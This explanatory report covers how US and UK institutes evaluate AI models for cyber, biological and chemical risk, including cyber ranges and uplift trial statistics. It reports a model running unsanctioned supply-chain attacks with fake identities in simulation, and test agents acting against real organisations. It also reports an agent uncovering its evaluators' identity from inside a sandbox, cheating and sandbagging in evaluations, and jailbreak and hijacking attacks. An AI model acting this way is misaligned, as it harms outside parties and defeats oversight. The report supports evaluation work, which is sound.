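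The next DeepSeek evaluation gave less support to the secretary's argument. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close to DeepSeek's in both ability and price per token, and the calculation counted only tasks that both models solved. CAISI published this result seven months after reporting that DeepSeek's models were expensive, which is some evidence that it doesn't choose its findings to suit the administration.

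The institute rated V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek did. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the institute's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers keep mostly private, V4 Pro solved 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

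A government that wanted to show an American lead could choose tests that produce one. The institute says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not select any based on results. This rules out dropping the tests on which DeepSeek did well, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks were the right ones to begin with. The eight-month estimate gave equal weight to five fields, and the models were almost level in mathematics, so a different mix of fields would have produced a different lag.

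The mixture did change, because the GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. The lags of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 are therefore not strictly comparable, and the difference between them isn't good evidence that China is catching up.

Z.ai also rated its model more highly than the institute did. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best open-weight one at its release, but measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. These are some of its scores, in percent:

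| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber, public) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
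| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

The two software tests invite the conclusion that the Chinese models had trained on the public questions. They trail GPT-5.5 by 6 or 7 points on the public test and by 34 to 36 on the private one. Contamination may be part of the reason, but the cyber benchmarks are public too, and the gaps there are also large. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much. The science and mathematics questions are close to saturated, with all five models scoring in the nineties. (The institute estimated V4 Pro's 32% from a subset of the tasks, so that figure is rougher than the rest.)

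GLM-5.2 did better on security than one would expect from the 2025 DeepSeek results. In a simulated office, testers used whichever of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked best against each model, and none ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. When the institute's automatic system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

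The safeguard results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even after the testers tried a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software attacks and stated no malicious intent. It seems to have responded more to the wording of a request than to the work involved. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

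This comparison was less even than the one for abilities. The institute turned the outer filters back on for the American models, to match the versions the public uses, but added none to the Chinese models. It explains that someone who runs an open-weight model at home would have no such filters. That choice is reasonable if the worry is misuse, but it makes the comparison less useful to a department that plans to buy a complete service, because a company offering GLM-5.2 to customers could add its own filters. The institute also describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts, and a skilled user can remove the refusals altogether.

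A model that refuses less can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face needed a model that would handle attack material to investigate a break-in, and used GLM-5.2 after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, at first without its weights. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. The US institute's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own test on October 30. The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超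 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Do the institutes agree with each other?

UK AISI had also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using its own hacking tasks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short tasks. The American institute had also judged Opus 4.6 to be GLM-5.2's nearest equal in cyber ability. Because the two teams used mostly different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

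The British team also had the models attack a simulated company network, a longer task. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The team treats this lag as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. Overall, the team estimated that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This lag suggests roughly how long defenders have before similar abilities become available to anyone, without the original safeguards.

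The newer models were also cheap to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, which may partly make up for its lower ability.

In 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual cyber tests.

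Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It reached the end in one of its ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

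The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They had reason to be cautious, because two published scores for the same model on that benchmark can differ by more than the stated error. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test but 21.4%, give or take about a point, in the American assessment two weeks earlier. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

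### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Short hacking exercises test one skill at a time, while a real break-in may take dozens of steps on several machines. The range in the Kimi K3 test, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete every step and take control of the whole network. The model starts inside the network.

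Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level short exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment.

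OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level soon afterward. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI saw a broader trend of models getting better at hacking as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. Digital Today reports that in one exercise, GPT-5.5 took a little over ten minutes to do a job that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

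A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what leading models can do. The successes on Cooling Tower support this better than the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time could quite easily finish three attempts in one set of ten and six in the next.

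By then the institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike the older ranges, has no route deliberately left for the attacker to find, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

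GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved the range in all 12 runs when the institute tested a pre-release version in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

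Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability under the test's conditions. If the true success rate were below about 78%, this would happen less than one time in 20. But the conditions favored the models, because the institute had turned off their cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result therefore doesn't mean that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company's network. UK AISI still said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability.

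In all these tests, the institute told the model to attack, but it has also studied whether a model will attack targets that nobody authorized. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers asked the unreleased GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and another language model simulated everything that followed. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

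In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra ran unsanctioned supply-chain attacks 29.2% of the time, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did (Constantin, 2026). The institute designed the scenarios to look for this behavior, and the filters meant to block it were turned off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The comparison with the two earlier models is more informative and suggests that the problem was getting worse.

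### What a test can miss

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation or a test that stopped too soon. Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so UK AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit. Its failure on Cooling Tower also provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

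Testers respond by using more computing and by checking their setup against the developer's published results, as the Americans did with GLM-5.2. But UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes the measured ability of agents and even how fast the best models seem to be improving, which makes old and new scores harder to compare. Testers also can't try every way to improve a model's performance. In its study of open-weight models, UK AISI said it had made no special effort to do so and had probably underestimated the models slightly, so the real lag may be a little shorter than four to seven months.

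A model may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem the Network's guide doesn't resolve. In April 2026, UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research history. A model could use such information to appear safer during a test, though this result doesn't show that OpenClaw changed its behavior.

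A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber ability evaluations. In the autumn it released a tool called Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

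More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests, but they can be more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later traced an attempted supply-chain attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and has since tightened the security of its test systems. The fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra avoided this risk because no action could reach a real computer, but a simulated internet may be less convincing to a model than the real one.

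A simulated network is also easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The Last Ones has no staff responding to the intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model can spend hours making mistakes that a competent security team might notice in minutes. After Mythos Preview's success, UK AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy was better secured than the earlier ranges but still had no active defenders.

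The British government is also trying to learn from real systems. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) argued that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding, and described work on using leading models in the government's own cyber defense. (DSIT is the science and technology department that houses UK AISI.) Trials like these can show whether a model helps defenders with the untidy systems they actually have. They can't replace the ranges, because no department would let a model attack its live network without restraint.

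Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US institute and now runs an AI company, has a more basic complaint about when models are tested. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares the present system to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the manufacturer learns that the chip failed but not which step caused the fault. Taylor wants government evaluators to work with the developers' own teams, and the institute to publish some of its evaluations of frontier models alongside the classified ones. Earlier testing would give developers more time to fix what the evaluators found, but evaluators who work beside a team every day may find it harder to criticize.

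Publishing tests could help people evade them. Taylor replies that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust them because experts can examine them. The comparison works better for testing methods than for test questions. An encryption method stays secure after publication because the key is secret, but developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not.

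## How do institutes measure whether AI helps people do biological or chemical harm?

Institutes rely on indirect evidence of whether AI helps people do biological or chemical harm: models' answers to science questions, experts' judgments of those answers, and trials in which people attempt harmless tasks with and without AI. They can't test this directly by asking volunteers to make a weapon, whereas they can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network.

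### Why correct answers aren't enough

Question sets are the cheapest of these methods. One widely used set, WMDP, has expert-written multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models with human experts on the chemistry part. The experts scored 43.3%, and every model did better. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 79.4%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good home computer, scored 53.2%.

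The paper reasonably takes the scores as a sign that dual-use chemical knowledge is now widely accessible. But the scores don't show that a home computer running Llama is more dangerous than a chemist, who also has practical skill, a laboratory and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. Multiple-choice questions test none of these. The set is also no longer much use for identifying dangerous models, since small models from 2025 already outscore the experts.

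CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2024 response to NIST that the WMDP benchmark is meant for chatbots, not for specialized models of chemistry and biology. A WMDP score is therefore of little use for assessing specialized models such as those that design proteins.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends estimating how much danger a model adds by starting with a particular kind of person and the tools that person already has. The evaluator then asks which bottleneck the model removes and how this changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of what the person could do, or the expertise needed to do it.

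To see why the bottleneck matters, suppose a harmless laboratory procedure has five steps. A beginner has a 90% chance of getting each of four steps right but only a 5% chance on the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. A chatbot that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this only to 3.6%, while one that improves the chance on the hard step from 5% to 50% raises it to 33%. Both chatbots might get the same score on questions about the procedure.

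### Asking experts to judge the answers

An expert who reads a model's full answer can judge qualities that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. The answer may be correct but too vague to follow, detailed but wrong on the crucial point, or limited to what an introductory textbook covers. Because expert time is expensive, evaluators often have a language model grade the answers instead.

That substitution works poorly in specialized science, according to *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering 12 disciplines. The paper argues that automatic judges lack the necessary knowledge and rely on superficial features of the wording, so their scores differ greatly from the real risk. It also criticizes existing question sets for testing factual recall instead of realistic misuse. The paper's own automatic scorer looks up reference material before it grades an answer, and the paper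 reports that this scorer agrees with expert annotations better than the alternatives do. This is a useful improvement, but the experts are themselves estimating what a reader could do with an answer, so a scorer that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), CSET researcher Batalis recommends treating every safety evaluation as an experiment and asking what it measured and which claims that supports. In Batalis's example from cell biology, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, an expert's rating of an AI's answer as accurate and detailed doesn't show whether a beginner could use it. The direct way to test that is to give the answer to beginners.

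### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, has a little of all three kinds of evidence. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop, and experts from the US institute and other agencies advised on the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions resemble ones a working chemist might ask, and the asker's purpose is deliberately unclear.

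In *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), Scale asked the models to rate how serious the dual-use risk was in various scenarios, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. This may help explain why the models so often answered questions they had flagged as dual-use. A model that can't distinguish a serious risk from a trivial one has no good basis for refusing selectively, even if it flags the topic as sensitive.

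Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored around 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a language model and around 48% with one. This comes closer to measuring uplift than the models' own scores do, but the announcement omits the number of participants, the margin of error, and what help the unaided participants could use. If they couldn't search the internet, some of the 16-point difference may come from being able to look things up at all. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much a novice gains, but people with chemistry degrees aren't novices.

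The assisted participants also did no better than the average model alone (about 50%), and much worse than the best model (about 67%). The comparison is rough, because the announcement doesn't say which model the participants used or whether they were given all the questions. Still, it suggests that people may not get all the help a model can provide.

Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells testing and evaluation services to governments and companies. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that "we could easily go build this over and over again" in whatever fields the government cares about. Scale therefore has a reason to make its test look revealing and further tests look necessary, though little reason to make models look safe. Since the questions are secret, the institute could have chemists with no connection to Scale review a sample of questions and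 answers.

### How an uplift trial works

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group an AI system and compare the results. NIST's November draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is still open for comments, and the final version could take as long as that of AI 800-2.

Evaluators need the guidance because they don't agree on what uplift means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have counted any improvement in people's performance as uplift. UK AISI's 2024 definition concerned how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has seldom used the word, and has applied it to improvements between model versions,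 which need not involve people. Three organizations could therefore each report "low uplift" to a government and mean different things.

Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for such trials, based on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. To illustrate the main design choices with a harmless task, suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners measure the vitamin C in orange juice, a common school experiment.

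Institutes first need a control group to compare with the people using AI. If the control group has no sources to consult, the trial measures the value of having any information at all. Internet search is a more realistic alternative for most purposes, but many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers would have to block these summaries or accept that they are comparing a stronger AI system with a weaker one.

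The participants should resemble the people the government is worried about. Students are easy to recruit, but results from chemistry students may not apply to professionals or to people with no laboratory experience. Skill with AI also matters, because a participant who accepts the chatbot's first answer may get much less from it than one who sends photographs, asks follow-up questions and checks the replies. An institute that wants to know what a determined person could achieve should probably train the AI group to use the chatbot first, much as it would improve the prompts in an automated test.

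A good outcome measure for the orange juice task is whether the participant's result falls within, say, 5% of the true value, which the organizers know in advance. The quality of the written report would be a worse measure. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the skill the trial is meant to measure. Speed has a similar weakness, since a chatbot can help someone reach a wrong answer quickly. Any human graders shouldn't know which participants had the chatbot.

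Finally, researchers should write down their analysis plan before they see the data, so that they can't search through many outcomes for one that looks impressive. Kelly and colleagues want reports to include the exact model version, the prompts and settings, the interface and any departures from the plan. They describe several levels of openness, in which researchers disclose what they did, share their data and materials, or have an independent party verify the work. Sharing everything may be unwise in a biological trial, even one with a safe task. But an independent party can check the work without publishing it, and a government institute with cleared staff would be a natural choice.

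### When a trial "finds no uplift"

Suppose that 40 people try the orange juice task with the chatbot and 40 try it without. Ten of the first group succeed (25%) and four of the second (10%). The difference is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, it runs from about 8 to 22.

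Both trials have the same best estimate, that the chatbot more than doubled the success rate. But the small trial's interval includes zero, so a newspaper could report that it "found no significant uplift", while the larger trial would get the opposite headline. The two results don't contradict each other, because the small trial is compatible with both a useless chatbot and one that adds 31 points. A government that took the small trial as reassurance would be reading far too much into it.

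If the true success rates were 25% with AI and 10% without it, a trial with 40 people per group would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than half the time. With 200 per group, it would fail only about 2% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 100 people per group, each of whom might need laboratory space, materials and supervision for days or weeks.

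Showing that a model gives no important help takes even more people. The researchers have to decide beforehand how small a benefit they would ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points, and 10% of each group succeeds. Even though the observed difference is zero, they would need about 280 people per group to get the top of the interval below 5 points. With only 40 per group, it would be at 13 points.

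Kelly and colleagues also propose a stricter threshold for novel causal claims. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference, and Kelly and colleagues would lower this to 0.5%. The orange juice trial would then need about 170 people per group instead of 100 to keep the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. The stricter threshold makes sense in science, where false discoveries waste years of other people's work. It suits safety decisions less well, because missing a real danger may do more harm than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking researchers to focus more on the size of an effect and its interval than on a pass-or-fail test. An official deciding whether to ask for more safeguards should probably consider the top of the interval as well as the middle.

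Averages can also hide differences between participants. The chatbot might help practiced users a great deal and everyone else very little, and practiced users may be the ones an institute most needs to know about. If they made up a quarter of the larger trial, there would be only 50 of them per group to compare. At success rates of 25% and 10%, the margin of error would be about 15 points, nearly as large as in the small trial.

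### A trial in a real laboratory

In 2025, a research group called Active Site ran a wet-lab trial, in which participants worked with real materials and equipment, to test whether language models helped novices with a demanding biological procedure. The trial did not show that the models gave them an advantage.

One popular explanation for results like this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Written instructions don't make a beginner competent in the laboratory. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better chatbots wouldn't help much, and governments wouldn't need to worry much about progress in text-based models.

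Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reading the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. They found a simpler problem, that the models often gave incorrect advice. In one case, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong materials and method for a step, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The advice also became more accurate overall between the two years.

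This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial. Participants who follow bad instructions will fail however skilled they are at lab work, so we can't tell from the trial how much a lack of tacit knowledge would have held them back if the advice had been right. Better advice may still not make novices more successful, because a lack of tacit knowledge could become the next obstacle. Only a new trial with current models could settle that, but those models would be out of date by the time researchers had recruited participants, run the trial and analyzed the results.

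The transcripts also show the value of recording what happens during a trial. A bare success rate would have left the two explanations indistinguishable.

### What can go wrong in a trial

For the RAND working paper *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labor about the problems of running uplift trials. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of the interviews, the standard assumptions of a trial fit badly with AI because the models change quickly, people's ordinary use of AI changes with them, participants differ widely in how well they use it, and real workplaces are hard to isolate.

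A developer may update a chatbot halfway through a study, whereas a pill can stay the same throughout a medical trial. Suppose that 15% of the first 100 people in the orange juice trial's AI group succeed with one version, and 35% of the next 100 succeed with an improved version. The trial would report a success rate of 25%, which describes neither version. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for the whole study, which is easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. With either kind, the result will apply to a model at least as old as the study.

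Control groups are hard to keep away from AI, since almost any participant with a phone can use a chatbot without telling anyone. If a quarter of the orange juice control group used one and got the full benefit, the group's success rate would rise from 10% to almost 14%. The measured difference would shrink from 15 points to about 11, and the researchers would need nearly twice as many people to detect it. This error makes the model look less helpful than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than the opposite error. Supervising participants in a laboratory helps, but if the task takes weeks, they can still use a chatbot at home.

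People also talk to each other. A participant with a chatbot may pass on a useful tip to someone at the next bench. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole laboratories to one condition or the other, as Kelly and colleagues suggest for cases where participants influence each other. It costs them precision, because people in the same laboratory share equipment and supervisors and tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is

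effective number = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of people in each laboratory and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more than strangers') to 1 (identical). With ten people per laboratory and a ρ of 0.1, a group of 200 provides about as much information as 105 separate people would. The interval for the larger orange juice trial would widen from 8–22 points to about 5–25.

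Nearly everyone now has access to some AI, so it isn't obvious what the control group should represent. Kelly and colleagues note that many capability thresholds used to judge AI systems refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the person in the comparison already uses AI. A new model could be compared with the best open-weight model, since anyone can already download that, but this would measure only what a single release adds. Suppose each year's model raises beginners' success by another 5 points, from 10% to 15%, then 20%, then 25%. Each release would look minor next to the one before, though together they would have added 15 points. Each step would also be very hard to detect. An ordinary trial would need nearly 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase from 10% to 15%. An institute could track both the yearly change and the total by keeping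 one control group without AI and another with an older model.

The interviewees' solutions include standard libraries of tasks and testing systems that track versions. With a shared library, two institutes could give different participants the same task, then combine the results into a larger sample than either could gather alone. The tasks would need to be replaced occasionally to avoid contamination.

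### Do safe tasks predict dangerous ones?

Researchers use stand-in tasks that require some of the same skills as a dangerous task without the danger. They have to guess which skills matter. If the stand-in leaves out the hardest part of the real task, a trial could find a large benefit from AI that would disappear in practice. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory also don't have to get materials or avoid attention, as someone planning harm would.

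Trials with volunteers may also underestimate how much AI could help, because volunteers usually have limited time and no strong reason to persist, while a determined person might spend months on a problem and consult several models. A chatbot will explain how to measure vitamin C but may refuse to help with something dangerous, so a trial with a harmless task measures what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed. An institute needs separate tests of the safeguards to estimate the risk from the version that the public can use.

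In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large even for a good trial, because estimating the chance of an attack from a success rate on a stand-in task also requires knowing how many people want to cause harm, how many of them would use AI, and how well the stand-in predicts performance on the real task. An uplift trial doesn't measure any of these, but it can still rank models by how much they help if the conditions are the same for each.

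Newer tests measure what the model can do without a human participant. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI reported for its latest model in November 2026. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. This is a good way to avoid contamination, but the sample is very small. If OpenAI scored each answer as right or wrong and the model got about half right, the margin of error would be 21 percentage points either way. Another test measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms.

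Tests in a simulated laboratory cost less than recruiting hundreds of volunteers, and an evaluator can repeat them for every new version of a model. They also cover a risk that an uplift trial could miss. If a model can plan an experiment and operate automated equipment, a novice's lack of manual skill matters less, so a trial in which volunteers do everything by hand may understate what they could do with a robotic laboratory. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and may leave out spilled samples, mislabeled bottles and unreliable equipment. Handling these problems takes tacit knowledge, which wet-lab trials exist to test.

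## What biological and chemical safety guidance have the institutes produced?

An uplift trial may show that a model helps beginners with laboratory work, but not what the developer should do about it. The US institute has published much less on how developers should respond than on measurement. Its main guidance on misuse is a January 2025 draft that it apparently never finished. NIST's other work in this area, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, is about to become binding for many American laboratories, although a different part of NIST seems to do that work.

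### Seven objectives for developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance, mainly for organizations that build large general-purpose models. It covers only deliberate misuse, and only the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. It sets seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
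2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organization manages the risk.

The first objective applies before training begins. The developer looks at similar models already in use and writes "threat profiles". Each profile describes who might misuse the new model, the chain of tasks they would need to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The developer then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, allowing for the tools those people already have and for obstacles such as limited access to materials. The reasoning is similar to that in the five-step laboratory example, where help with an easy step hardly changed the chance of finishing.

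Next, the developer decides which protections each ability would call for, and what it will do if tests show that those protections aren't good enough. The strongest advice concerns models that are safe only while they stay secret. If the developer learns that theft of such a model has become more likely, it should adjust or halt development until it has the risk under control.

The institute suggests that developers start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also suggests that they hire red teams, people who try to get past the safeguards. A red team working on biology will normally need a harmless stand-in task, and the institute says this task should be at least as easy as the harmful one. Otherwise the team might fail only because the stand-in was too hard, and the developer would learn nothing about the safeguards.

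Under the draft, developers judge a model's risk against their own tolerance, which may reflect their legal obligations. The draft doesn't set a level of risk at which they should hold a model back, so two companies could follow all seven objectives with the same model and make opposite decisions about releasing it.

### What the second draft added

The institute released its first draft in July 2024 and received feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). The second draft adds two appendices, which FR Tracker (2025) describes as applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix is about 16 pages long, roughly the same as the account of all seven objectives, which suggests that the institute thought general advice wasn't enough for this area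 of risk.

The second draft also includes more guidance for organizations other than the original developer, which the Center for AI Policy welcomed in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). For example, cloud companies can help protect a model's parameters from theft, and websites that host models can watch for misuse.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had wanted the institute to admit how little anyone knew about measuring misuse. It proposed labeling practices "aspirational" wherever the institute couldn't offer technical guidance. The second draft doesn't go that far, but it says some objectives may be out of reach for now because of the state of the science. It also says that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it.

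Specialized biological models get less attention. The guidelines are for "dual-use foundation models", which the 2023 executive order defined as models trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters. A small protein-design model trained only on biological data would not qualify. The institute acknowledges that people can misuse many smaller, specialized models, but the guidelines' scope section leaves them to other guidance.

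### Is the draft still in force?

NIST published the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had called for it. NIST still accepted comments until March 15. It does not appear to have finished, replaced or withdrawn the document since. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the institute's news still included the second draft and no later version.

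The order's revocation doesn't fully explain the delay, because the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which a president can't revoke. The institute has also continued to issue guidance, including three other documents in the same series and, more recently, practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. The most likely explanation is that a general guide to misuse is a lower priority for the new administration than it was for the old one.

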